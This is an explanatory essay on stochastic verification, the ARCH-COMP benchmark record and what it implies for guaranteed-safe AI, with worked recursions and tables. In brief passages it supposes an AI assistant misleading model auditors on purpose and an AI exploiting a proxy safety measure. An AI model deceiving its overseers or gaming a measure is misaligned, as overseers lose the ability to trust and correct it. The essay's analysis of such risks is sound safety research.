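# What the scale of stochastic verification benchmarks says about the tractability of guaranteed-safe AI

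## What stochastic verification computes and what guaranteed-safe AI asks for

Guaranteed-safe AI is a proposal to make AI systems safe through mathematical guarantees, instead of relying mostly on testing as developers do now. A developer would deploy a system only with a number, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm, and reasons to believe that number is correct in a mathematical model of the system's surroundings. The closest existing practice is stochastic verification, in which engineers compute the probability that a machine under random disturbance stays within safe limits. Since 2018, tool builders have compared their stochastic verification tools in a recurring competition, ARCH-COMP. According to its reports, the tools could handle only small systems. Whether that counts against guaranteed-safe AI depends on what the tools compute and what the proposal requires.

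### A room under random disturbance

One of the smallest systems in the competition is a heated room. Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, give its temperature x at step k + 1 as

x(k+1) = (1 − β − θu) x(k) + θ T_h u + β T_e + R ς(k), with u = 0.8 − 0.012 x(k).

The outside air is at T_e = −15 °C and the heater at T_h = 45 °C, and the factors β = 0.06 and θ = 0.145 set how fast heat passes between each and the room. The quantity u acts as a thermostat, falling as the room warms. The last term is the disturbance, a random number ς(k) drawn anew at every step and scaled by R = 0.1. At 20 °C, the equation without the disturbance gives 19.93 °C for the next step, and the disturbance adds 0.1 °C on average, so the room hovers near 20 °C.

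A stochastic system is one, like this room, whose next state depends on its present state, any control input and chance. The state is the list of quantities that, together with the control input and the disturbance, determines what happens next. The dimension is the number of continuous quantities in the state, which is one for the room and up to 50 in the competition's benchmarks. The noise model is the probability distribution the modeller assumes for the disturbance, here an exponential distribution with rate 1, whose draws average 1 and are never negative. The horizon is the number of steps, or the length of time, over which a claim about the system must hold.

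The claim concerns regions of the state space. The room starts between 19.5 and 20 °C, and it is unsafe at 17 °C or below and at 23 °C or above. The temperatures between those two limits form the safe set. The safety probability is the chance that the state stays in the safe set for the whole horizon or, as *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023) puts it, that the first exit comes after the last step. Many problems add a target set, a region the system ought to reach. The reach-avoid probability is the chance of reaching the target within the horizon without first entering an unsafe region. The room has no target, but we could add one by asking for the probability that it reaches 21 °C within ten steps and stays below 23 °C on the way.

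The result depends heavily on the noise model. Because an exponential draw is never negative, the disturbance in this room only adds heat. Without disturbance the temperature settles at about 19.6 °C, so a room that starts between 19.5 and 20 °C can never cool to the lower limit of 17 °C, and that limit tests nothing. Overheating is possible but very unlikely, since a jump from 20 to 23 °C in one step needs a draw above 30 from a distribution with mean 1, which has a probability of roughly 5 in 100 trillion. The model leaves out disturbances that remove heat, such as a window left open in winter, which would change the answer completely.

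### Computing the probability backwards

Write S for the safe set and 1_S(x) for a function that equals 1 when x lies in S and 0 otherwise. Multiply 1_S over all the states of one run, from step 0 to the horizon N. The product is 1 if the run never left the safe set and 0 if it did, so its expected value is the safety probability. *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming* (2022), which credits this encoding to a 2008 paper by Abate and others, evaluates the expectation from the last step to the first. Let V_k(x) be the probability of staying safe from step k to step N, given that the state at step k is x. Then

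V_N(x) = 1_S(x),

V_k(x) = 1_S(x) · E[V_{k+1}(x′) | x],

where x′ is the random next state and E the expected value. The first line holds because at the last step only the present state matters. The second multiplies two requirements together: the system must be safe now, and it must stay safe from wherever it lands next. The answer for a system that starts in x is V_0(x).

A three-state chain illustrates the recursion. In this simpler model of the room, the state is comfortable, warm or overheated, and only overheated is unsafe. The room moves between states with the following probabilities, which are invented for the example.

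| State now | Next: comfortable | Next: warm | Next: overheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Warm | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Take a horizon of three steps. At the end, V_3 is 1 for comfortable, 1 for warm and 0 for overheated, and it stays 0 for overheated throughout. One step earlier:

- V_2(comfortable) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1
- V_2(warm) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

These values feed the next step back:

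- V_1(comfortable) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98
- V_1(warm) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.74

And these feed the last:

- V_0(comfortable) = 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.74 = 0.956
- V_0(warm) = 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.74 = 0.712

A room that starts comfortable therefore stays safe for three steps with probability 0.956. It can overheat at step two (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02), or at step three after staying comfortable for one step (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.018) or staying warm for one step (0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.006). These probabilities add up to 0.044, which confirms the result, since 1 − 0.044 = 0.956.

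For a comfortable room, the safety probability is 1 over one step, 0.98 over two and 0.956 over three, and in this chain it keeps falling towards zero as the horizon grows. A safety probability is therefore incomplete without a horizon. Abate and colleagues give a horizon for the other systems they ran the same tool on, but not for the heated room.

The same recursion computes a reach-avoid probability if we set V to 1 on the target and update only the safe states outside it. From the warm state, the probability of becoming comfortable within two steps without overheating is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65. If a controller can choose among actions, the recursion uses the action that maximises the expected value at each state and step. *A Unifying Perspective* proves that a deterministic rule that depends only on the current state and step can achieve the highest safety probability that any rule can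 achieve.

With three states, each step back takes a few multiplications. The heated room can be at any temperature in a continuous range, so V_k is a curve, and computing each point on it requires an integral over the noise. In general, no formula gives the result. *Upper bounds for the reach-avoid probability via robust optimization* (2015) called dividing the states and control inputs into a grid the only established way to approximate the solution. Other tools search for a function that provably bounds the probability, without computing V.

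### Bounds, enclosures and estimates

Since exact probabilities are mostly out of reach, tools return substitutes, and the substitutes differ in what they entitle anyone to conclude.

A certified bound is a limit that provably holds in the model. For safety, the useful bound is a lower bound on the probability of staying safe, such as "at least 0.999". Any approximation must understate that probability, because even a small error in the other direction invalidates the guarantee. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) defines the task as deciding whether the safety or reach-avoid probability meets a threshold from every permitted starting state. Its safety recursion computes the probability of failure, so a guarantee needs an overestimate, while its reach-avoid recursion computes the probability of success, so a guarantee needs an underestimate.

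A certified bound can be true but useless. In the three-state chain, the risk of overheating in any one step is at most 0.2, so the risk over three steps is at most 0.6 and the probability of safety is at least 0.4. The actual probability of safety is 0.956. Over five steps, the same argument gives a lower bound of zero, which is vacuous because every probability is at least zero.

The heated room has a published bound of this type. *PRoTECT* (Wooding, Horbanov and Lavaei, 2024) describes a tool that takes a starting region, an unsafe region and a horizon and returns a lower bound on the safety probability. For the room, the 2025 competition report lists a bound of 0.999, computed in about a tenth of a second. On the equation as printed, the true risk over any modest horizon is many orders of magnitude below the one in a thousand this bound allows, so the bound is sound but loose. It is also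 hard to recheck. The method requires one of its constants to exceed another, and the values printed for the room violate that condition, probably because an exponent was omitted. The report also lists about 0.99 for the same room from a second tool, AMYTISS. That figure is a probability computed in a grid model, and the table gives no margin for the error between the grid model and the room itself.

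A numerically sound enclosure is a pair of numbers with a proof that the true probability lies between them, even after accounting for errors from gridding and computer arithmetic. Each number is a certified bound, and the gap between them is the uncertainty that remains. A value with an estimated error has no such proof, so its true error could be larger than the estimate.

A statistical estimate comes from running the model many times and counting. It carries a confidence interval, usually at 95 per cent, which means that the procedure produces an interval containing the truth in about 95 of 100 repetitions. The competition report sets the varieties side by side for a rare event at a sewage facility, with four sizes of buffer tank:

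| Buffer (million litres) | hpnmg: value with estimated error | ProbReach: upper bound | modes: estimate ±10% | Run time of modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.21 × 10⁻³ | 1.21 × 10⁻³ | 1.14 × 10⁻³ | 1 s |
| 34 | 1.54 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.48 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.49 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 s |
| 38 | 1.44 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.49 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 67 s |
| 42 | 9.73 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.15 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.45 × 10⁻⁷ | 865 s |

For the buffers of 34 and 42 million litres, the upper bound is below hpnmg's value by far more than hpnmg's estimated error. Either one of the tools is wrong or the two analysed slightly different versions of the facility. Abate and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy. The estimates from modes, a simulator, do not resolve it, because their intervals contain both values. For the 38-million-litre buffer, the interval ends at 1.42 × 10⁻⁵ and just misses hpnmg's value, which can happen by chance with a 95 per cent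 interval.

The last column shows that run time grows about tenfold each time the event becomes about ten times rarer. Past some point, plain sampling finds no events at all. In a lane-change scenario with two autonomous vehicles, the same report gives a collision probability of 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ from a method that concentrates on the runs closest to a crash, while plain sampling returned zero. If n runs produce no collisions, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the probability is below about 3/n, so ruling out a risk of 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ would take about 5.5 million runs without a collision.

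### The three parts of guaranteed-safe AI

The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the standard definition of a guaranteed-safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its environment. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and it should encode the risks that society is willing to run. The verifier supplies the guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. The world model should also cover every potential future effect relevant to the specification, and overestimate those effects where feasible.

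An appendix puts this in symbols. A policy π chooses an action based on past observations and actions. A world model m gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next for each state and action. The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system qualifies if the verifier's result falls in a permissible range. The heated room example has a counterpart to each of these.

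| Part | In the heated room |
|---|---|
| Policy | The thermostat rule u = 0.8 − 0.012x |
| World model | The temperature equation with its exponential noise |
| Safety specification | Stay between 17 and 23 °C for the whole horizon |
| Verifier | The tool that returns "at least 0.999" |
| Permissible range | For example, 0.999 to 1 |

So the room is close to a small guaranteed-safe system, and this is not a coincidence. Dalrymple and colleagues cite guarantees that a controller will keep a physical system in a safe region as routine examples of specifications people can already write. Alessandro Abate, a co-author of their paper, is also an organiser of the competition's stochastic category.

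The proposal does require more in a few places. The room's world model uses a single noise distribution, whereas the definition allows a set of distributions, to cover cases where nobody can responsibly assign a probability. Human behaviour is the main example. The model could list many ways a person might act, and the verifier would have to establish safety under each. The condition on relevant effects is also harder to meet than it looks. Under the proposal, a world model need only describe what matters to the specification, but for the room even that would include the open window.

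They give a calculation for errors in the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a verifier has proved that a policy meets a specification over n steps. Then the policy should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, that bound is 0.997 over three steps and 0.37 over a thousand. A perfect proof doesn't slow this decline, so a long horizon is as much a problem for the world model as for the verifier.

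"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers from level 0, no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. Certified bounds and numerically sound enclosures belong at level 9, a sound bound on the probability of failure. Where no proof can be found, the paper's definition also allows estimates that converge on the truth with more computation. But the paper says strong guarantees need level 8 or above, and level 8 requires knowing how much of the state space a finite computation has left uncovered. A confidence interval from simulation does not meet that standard. Entries in the competition's tables that rely on sampling are therefore weaker evidence for guaranteed-safe AI than those that rely on proof, even when the sampled systems are larger.

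### The competition

ARCH-COMP takes its name from the workshop that hosts it, Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems. Hybrid systems mix continuous quantities, such as a temperature, with discrete ones, such as an on/off switch. The competition's stochastic category has run in most years since 2018, but not in 2024. Some of its tools assess the probability that a given system reaches some region, and others synthesise a controller that steers the system to a target while keeping it safe.

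The organisers call it a friendly competition, and the 2025 report names no winner. The report's stated purposes are to provide a common reference for the state of the art and to introduce benchmarks. A ranking would mean little because several of the people who wrote the report also build the tools, the results come from different computers, and two tools often solve different versions of a benchmark with the same name. The tables are best read as a record of what tool-builders tried and the results they got.

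QComp, a sister event to ARCH-COMP, compares tools for stochastic processes that move among discrete states, like the three-state chain. ARCH-COMP differs in focusing on continuous state spaces, like that of the heated room. Its problems are therefore closer to those of guaranteed-safe AI when the world model has to describe physical quantities, although an AI system that acts in software would raise problems closer to QComp's.

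In principle, the recursion applies to systems of any dimension, from a heated room to the Earth's climate, and Dalrymple and colleagues include a "climate agent" with verified geoengineering plans among their proposed applications. In practice, Abate and colleagues introduced the one-dimensional room for tools that could not handle the full building benchmark, and they observe that tools that divide up the state space often struggle as the dimension rises. But people choose benchmarks for their own reasons, such as wanting several tools to be able to run them, so the size of the systems verified so far may not show how large a system could be verified.

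## Three readings of the benchmark record

Critics and advocates of guaranteed-safe AI largely agree that the systems engineers can verify today are far simpler than those the proposal would have to cover, but they disagree about what follows. Among the writers discussed below, the critics argue from Mars landers, self-driving cars and cell biology, and the advocates from theorem provers and the pace of AI progress. Neither side bases its case on ARCH-COMP, so any argument from the competition's results is a reconstruction that combines them with these writers' premises. Depending on the premises, the results count against the proposal, show limits that will soon be overcome, or have little bearing on it.

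### The record counts against the proposal

The argument moves from an easy case to a hard one.

1. A guarantee that an AI system will not cause serious harm requires a model of whatever the system could harm, and that usually includes people.
2. In ARCH-COMP, specialists start from exact equations and a known noise distribution, and most of the systems they verify still have only a handful of variables.
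3. The world in which a general AI system acts has vastly more variables, and nobody has exact equations for it.
4. AI will not help enough with modelling until it is already dangerous.
5. So nobody will have a verifiable model of that world in time for it to matter.

The second premise comes from the competition, where ten of the twelve benchmarks that Abate and colleagues tabulate have seven or fewer continuous variables. The other premises come from critics of provable AI safety, and some of the criticism is older than the current proposal. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that anyone could prove in advance that a general AI would never stray far from its initial goal. He made an exception for an imaginary design that would need an infeasible amount of computation.

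*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the fullest critique, starting with the difference between a proof about software and a proof about the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to prove that the design of a landing system's software contained no bugs. The proof did not cover the landing. About half of past Mars missions failed, and in one analysis that Dickson cites, programming faults made up roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would have removed only that fifth.

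Covering the rest would take a model of the physical world, which Dickson thinks is far beyond current science for the threats that worry AI researchers most. One such threat is an engineered virus, and Dickson argues that predicting its effects on people would require simulating it inside a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, which had 2 billion atoms and was chosen for its simplicity. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require data on its starting state, and when Google researchers mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the organ, the map took up 1.4 petabytes. Dickson concludes that developers will at best get guarantees about rough approximations of an AI system's behaviour over short periods.

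Dickson also argues from the absence of examples, and this part of the critique is the closest to an argument from ARCH-COMP. A proof that a drone cannot crash would be worth a lot of money even if general AI never arrived, so if such proofs were remotely practical, somebody would have produced some by now, and nobody has. The same reasoning applies to stochastic verification, since aircraft makers and grid operators already have good reason to want certified failure probabilities for large systems.

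On the fourth premise, which concerns timing, Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs but sees little sign that it will help with models and specifications. Human experts have spent millions of hours on physics, biological modelling and brain mapping without getting close to what a guarantee would need. Even AI systems equal to human experts, and several orders of magnitude more numerous, might not be enough, in which case help would have to wait for superintelligence. This is the weakest step in the critique. Two orders of magnitude would turn millions of expert hours into hundreds of millions, and slow progress so far is little evidence of what that much work could achieve.

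In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, raises a different problem of scale. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact would simplify the task, but the conclusions would not apply to the model that actually runs. Verifying the AI system's effects in a world model, as guaranteed-safe AI proposes, replaces this difficulty with that of showing that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather list specific threats and ask whether each one is real.

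Nora Ammann, a co-author of the position paper on guaranteed-safe AI, replied to both critics in early 2025 in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A comment beneath the reply, apparently by Hatfield-Dodds, calls it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can avoid being vacuous. A sound over-approximation is a model that allows everything the real system can do and some things it cannot. Allowing more makes the model easier to trust but weakens the guarantees that follow from it. The competition is directly relevant to this objection because it shows whether certified bounds stay informative as systems grow.

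Most of the critics' other objections do not depend on the competition's results and would gain little from them. Even if tools could handle a million variables, a proof would still be about a model, and the data on bodies and brains would still be missing. The benchmarks add a separate reason for doubt, because verifying even a perfect model can take more computation than is available. That reason counts only if guaranteed-safe AI needs models much larger than the benchmarks, and Dickson supports this by assuming that a useful model must be precise. Abate, who co-wrote both the competition report and the position paper, evidently does not regard the competition's results as fatal to the approach.

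### The limits will give way

Advocates see the same small systems as the product of a shortage of skilled labour.

1. Finding a proof can take an enormous search, but checking one is quick.
2. Splitting a proof into parts shrinks the search exponentially, and engineers can design systems so that their proofs split.
3. AI already beats people at other enormous searches, and it is improving at mathematics.
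4. A world model has to be sound but need not be exact or complete, and developers can renew a short guarantee instead of proving a long one.
5. So today's limits will recede as AI takes over the work that experts now do by hand.

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) presents the first two premises most clearly, arguing that only AI systems with machine-checkable safety proofs can be reliably controlled. Finding a proof can be hard because the number of candidate strings of symbols grows exponentially with the permitted length, but checking a candidate is easy by comparison. The checker for MetaMath, a library of formal mathematics, is about 300 lines of code and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. People could therefore use proofs from an AI system they do not trust, since a small trusted program can reject any false one.

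Splitting the proof in two makes the search much smaller. If each symbol has two possible values, a proof of length 2n has 2²ⁿ candidates, while two proofs of length n have 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ in total. For n = 20, that is about 1.1 trillion candidates against 2.1 million. Similarly, a grid with ten intervals per variable has a million cells for six variables, but two separate grids of three variables have 2,000 in total.

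Splitting a problem to reduce the work depends on knowing where to split it. A mathematician has to find the intermediate result that joins the two halves of a proof, and an engineer has to establish how each half of a system can affect the other. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that AI components often have no specification of their own, so there is nothing to prove about those components separately. They point to work by Sanjit Seshia, one of the co-authors, and others on automatically inferring how to divide a system into components and what contract each interface needs. If the parts interact strongly, the contracts become either very loose or as complicated as the system itself.

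In stochastic verification, checking a certificate also saves less work than the advocates suggest. Suppose an AI system supplies a table with a lower bound on the safety probability for every cell of a grid at every step. To check the table, a verifier must visit every cell at every step and confirm that the entry is no larger than the recursion allows. For a system with no choice of action, this is about as much work as computing the table from scratch. Checking does save work if the certificate is a short formula that holds across the whole state space, so this part of the advocates' case depends on methods that don't use grids.

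Tegmark and Omohundro support the third premise by citing the game-playing program AlphaZero and two results on MetaMath. A system from OpenAI proved 56.5 per cent of MetaMath's theorems in 2020, and one from Meta proved 82.6 per cent in 2022. Ammann reports that the share of problems proved on miniF2F, a set of formalised competition problems, rose from 26 to 63 per cent within a year. Provers have improved since then. These results make it likely that AI can relieve what was a severe shortage of people who write proofs.

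Dalrymple and colleagues describe how the remaining labour might be automated safely. One AI system would extract definitions and theorems from the mathematical literature and translate them into a formal language. Another would try to prove the theorems. Each success would provide training data for both. Because the prover would deal only with mathematics and a proof checker, it would learn little about people or the outside world, and developers could train it before they had AI systems that were dangerous in other ways.

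This answers the critics on proofs but not on models. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI system may need general intelligence before it can turn all its knowledge into verifiable code, and that some researchers would consider this too late. Their alternative is to have other AI tools extract the knowledge from the first system's network. Ammann expects help sooner, from assistants that suggest parts of a model, propose edits and produce counterexamples that expose gaps. People would still audit the models, since an assistant could be mistaken or could mislead them on purpose. Auditing limits how much labour AI can save, because if assistants write models a hundred times faster but people read them no faster, most of the gain is lost.

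The fourth premise matters most for the dispute with Dickson. Ammann argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can say what the temperature will be. Similarly, one could show that a virus cannot infect people without simulating a whole body. It would be enough to check each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius, and show that no pair lets the virus in. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann admits that the full scheme is too hard for current methods, but it is a far smaller problem than the one Dickson poses.

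Another of Ammann's examples is less helpful to the case. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in simulation, where its engineers modeled the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The simplification was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but as Ammann notes, it had no certified error bound. The example shows that a coarse model can work well, which few critics would deny, but not that anyone can prove such a model sound.

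Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. Second, an AI system that could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit.

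The reply about dangerous plans is weaker than it seems, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to account for everything that might follow from a policy. The attacker's model could also be as unreadable as the rest of its network. The point about assumptions is correct, but relying on an assumption takes more computation in verification than in testing, because a verifier has to compute its consequences across a whole state space.

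Guarantees that cover only a few steps would be easier to compute. Ammann describes an advanced controller that runs the system while a simpler one stands by. The verifier checks only that the next two or so steps will leave the system in a state from which the simpler controller can recover, and hands over control if they will not. The advanced controller, which may be impossible to analyse, therefore needs no long-horizon verification. But someone must still establish which states are recoverable, and recovery takes longer than two steps. This requires a long-horizon analysis of the simpler controller, with the same number of variables in its surroundings.

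How much this achieves depends on where people intend to use it. Ammann considers the approach suited to fields with solid science, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and unsuited to chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. The critical commenter, apparently Hatfield-Dodds, objects that advocates discuss such closed fields when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but general AI when arguing that they are necessary. Another commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work the approach would cover. Ammann answered that many narrow applications could add up to wide coverage, and that securing software and infrastructure would be valuable even without the rest.

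A dispute about DNA synthesis shows how much the required model can vary. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a sequence safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In a comment beneath Ammann's reply, Omohundro answers that the machine need only refuse any sequence that is not on a list approved by a biosafety board. That requires almost no world model, but the board's judgement about safety lies outside the proof. Omohundro's proposal is also more modest than some of what the advocates have written. Tegmark and Omohundro had envisaged systems that would produce only designs "provably safe for humans", and Dalrymple and colleagues include a model of how molecular structure relates to disease among their examples.

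### The record says little

It is also possible to doubt that the competition measures what either side cares about.

1. A small academic community runs ARCH-COMP's stochastic category, and its tools are young.
2. The organisers choose many benchmarks so that several tools can run them, which favours small systems.
3. So the size of the benchmarks does not show how large a system people could verify with a serious effort.
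4. Each benchmark comes with a model and a specification that are correct by definition, and for general AI these are the hardest parts to obtain.
5. So the record is weak evidence about guaranteed-safe AI in either direction.

The competition's own reports support the first two premises. *ARCH-COMP18 Category Report*, by Abate, Blom and colleagues, described the first edition, which had five benchmarks and six tools or frameworks. Five years later, *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* still placed stochastic tools at an early stage of development compared with tools for systems without randomness, and focused mainly on a set of minimal benchmarks that every tool could run. The 2025 report, by Abate and colleagues, has 17 authors at six universities. It again added simplified examples so that more tools could be compared.

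The results are also sparse. Abate and colleagues list 18 tools and 12 benchmarks, but tool builders have tried only about a quarter of the possible pairings. A blank entry could mean that a tool failed, that it was designed for another kind of problem, or that nobody had time to try it. But the table also marks cases in which a tool can handle a reduced version of a benchmark but not the full one, and lists high dimension as one of the reasons. Those entries are evidence of difficulty that the choice of benchmarks does not explain.

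Small benchmarks are only weak evidence of hard limits if organisers would probably choose them anyway to keep results comparable. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone starts out thinking hard and soft limits are equally likely. Suppose also that the probability of seeing small benchmarks is 0.95 if the limits are hard and 0.7 if they are soft. Seeing small benchmarks then raises the probability of hard limits from 0.5 to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.7), or about 0.58. A failed attempt at a larger system would be more informative, and so would a long period without growth despite efforts to achieve it.

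Both sides partly support the fourth premise. Dickson says that collecting data on a system's starting state is often the hardest and most expensive part of modelling it. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that engineers may be unable to write accurate models of human users, economies or ecosystems by hand. Machine learning could produce such models, but many learning methods assign high confidence to wrong predictions in new situations. The theoretical remedy is to weigh every possible model by how well it fits the data. Doing this exactly usually takes too much computation, so developers would have to rely on approximations.

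Writing specifications is a separate difficulty, and the ARCH-COMP benchmarks don't test it. The specification for the heated room is a pair of temperatures, so nobody disputes what counts as overheating. It is harder to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice because, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, harm depends on many facts about the world and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could substitute something measurable that usually accompanies harm, but an AI system optimising against that measure may find unusual cases where it fails to detect harmful advice.

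Verification is still necessary. A correct model gives no guarantee if it is too large to verify, so evidence that tools fail on large systems would count against any version of the proposal that depends on verifying such systems. Evidence that the tools succeed would count for less, because a tool that could verify a system with a thousand variables would not solve the problems of modelling and specification. Dalrymple and colleagues describe modelling, specification and large-scale verification as all difficult but do not rank them, so it remains unclear whether verification, which ARCH-COMP measures, is the easiest of the three.

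### What each reading leads us to expect

The three readings lead to different expectations on questions that evidence can help settle. The expectations in the table follow from the premises above, since these writers made no forecasts about the competition. The readings differ most on how large a model guaranteed-safe AI needs, which the competition cannot show, and least on the size of the benchmarks, because all three allow for small ones.

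| Question | The record counts against | The limits will give way | The record says little |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large are the verified systems? | Small, even when specialists attempt larger ones | Small with brute force, larger where tools exploit structure | Small mainly because organisers want comparable results |
| Have they grown since 2018? | Barely, despite better tools and hardware | Yes, with faster growth as AI does more of the work | No clear trend, or one that follows the choice of benchmarks |
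| Can tools avoid the cost of extra dimensions? | Only in special cases, or with bounds that become vacuous | Yes, when engineers design systems in separable parts | Sometimes, but the benchmarks are too few to show how often |
| How large a model does guaranteed-safe AI need? | Close to the full complexity of bodies, minds and societies | Modest, because a coarse but sound model of one field is enough | Uncertain, and correctness matters more than size |
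| Will AI help in time? | With proofs, but not with models until it is too late | With both, before AI becomes too dangerous to use | With proofs first, which leaves the harder problem open |

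## How large, how long-running and how noisy the verified systems are

Half of the competition's twelve established benchmarks have no more than two continuous variables, and the median is 2.5. Abate and colleagues' 2025 report gives the sizes and marks each horizon as finite or infinite. The table's horizon lengths and noise distributions also draw on *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* and *ARCH-COMP21 Category Report* (Abate, Blom and colleagues, 2021).

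| Benchmark | What it models | Continuous variables | Horizon | Source of randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric Brownian motion | A quantity that grows exponentially with random fluctuations | 1 | Finite (1 second) | Brownian motion, larger when the quantity is larger |
| Minimal examples | Two random clocks that race to decide what a quantity does next | 1–2 | Finite (10 or 12 time units) | Random waiting times |
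| Heated tank | Liquid level and temperature, with pumps and a valve that can fail | 2 | Finite (500 or 1,000 hours) | Random failures and repairs |
| Van der Pol oscillator | A nonlinear oscillator that settles into a cycle | 2 | Infinite | Uniform or Gaussian, depending on the version |
| Package delivery | An agent that carries a package across a plane | 2 | Infinite | Gaussian |
| Extended package delivery | The same task with more complex noise | 2 | Infinite | Mixture of two Gaussians |
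| Automated anaesthesia | A patient under sedation | 3 | Finite (10 steps) | Gaussian |
| Patrol robot | A robot that moves between two rooms | 4 | Infinite | Bounded or Gaussian, depending on the version |
| Building automation | Temperatures in a building | 7 | Finite (6 steps) | Gaussian |
| Autonomous vehicle | A BMW 320i that parks itself | 7 | Finite (32 steps) | Independent draws at each step |
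| Water sewage | A treatment plant during heavy rain | 11 | Finite (30 hours) | Random duration of the rain |
| Integrator chain | A chain in which each variable drives the one before it | 50 | Finite (5 steps in 2025) | Gaussian |

The number of continuous variables is only a rough guide to difficulty. The patrol robot has at most three, because its fourth variable represents a door that is either open or closed. The heated tank has only two continuous variables but also has 576 discrete states. No benchmark has more than 36 parameters, so a person could read and check each model in full. That would hardly be possible for a model of everything a general AI system might affect.

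The 2025 report also introduces two systems outside the twelve. One is the lane-change scenario, with five continuous variables for each of two cars. The other is a water distribution network with three variables, for which the report gives no results.

### The chain with 50 variables

The integrator chain is more than four times as large as the next-largest benchmark, but it is also the most regular. Each variable is the rate of change of the one before it, as velocity is of position and acceleration is of velocity, and the control input acts on the last variable. Eight parameters describe the system. The organisers use it to measure how tools scale, and tool builders can choose its length.

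FAUST², StocHy, AMYTISS and SReachTools first ran the chain in 2020. Abate, Blom and colleagues (2022), in *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report*, explain that the first three replace a continuous system with a finite model. Even with only two intervals per variable, a grid for 50 variables would have 2⁵⁰ cells, or about a quadrillion. SReachTools works without a grid, so it is the most likely of the four to have handled the full chain, but its original algorithms accept only linear systems with added noise.

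In the 2021 edition, Abate and colleagues compare tools on chains of two and three variables. Adding the third variable raised StocHy's run time from 5 seconds to 54 minutes and AMYTISS's from 9 seconds to 67 seconds. An extension of SReachTools called the Kernel Module took about 0.75 seconds for either chain and analysed chains of up to 10,000 variables in less than a minute.

The 10,000-variable result is the largest in the 2021 report, but it is not a certified bound. The Kernel Module works from samples of the system's behaviour, and the report says only that the module identified a safe starting state with a reach probability of approximately 1. By the standard that Dalrymple and colleagues set for strong guarantees, the result is an estimate. In 2025, tool builders ran the chain with two variables in IMPaCT and with three in PRoTECT.

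### What the tools certified for the larger systems

A tool can run on a large system without certifying anything about it. The 2025 results for IntervalMDP.jl show this clearly because they include both a lower and an upper bound for most of the systems tested.

The tool builds a finite abstraction, a finite model whose results carry over to the original system. It divides the state space into cells and treats each cell as a single state. Points in the same cell have slightly different chances of moving to any other cell, so the tool records a lower and an upper limit on each transition probability. The resulting model is called an interval Markov decision process. The tool then runs the backward recursion with the least favourable probabilities within those limits to get a lower bound on the probability of success. A second run with the most favourable probabilities gives an upper bound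 for the same controller.

| System | Variables | Cells | Total time | Average lower bound | Average gap between bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced patrol robot, reach a target | 2 | 441 | 4 s | 0.9999 | 0.00007 |
| Reduced patrol robot, also avoid an obstacle | 2 | 1,681 | 20 s | 0.9998 | 0.0002 |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 2,500 | 21 s | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Anaesthesia | 3 | 4,800 | 1 s | 0.34 | 0.66 |
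| Building | 4 | 1,225 | 0.2 s | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Building | 7 | 4,915,200 | 2.2 hours | Below 10⁻¹⁰ | Above 0.9999 |
| Vehicle | 7 | 157,500 | 31 hours | 0 | Not given |

The averages cover every cell in the grid, so they can hide good starting points. For anaesthesia, the best cell has a lower bound of 0.9998. But for both seven-variable systems, the tool found no starting point with a useful guarantee. Dimension is not the only source of difficulty, since the bounds for the two-variable oscillator are far apart.

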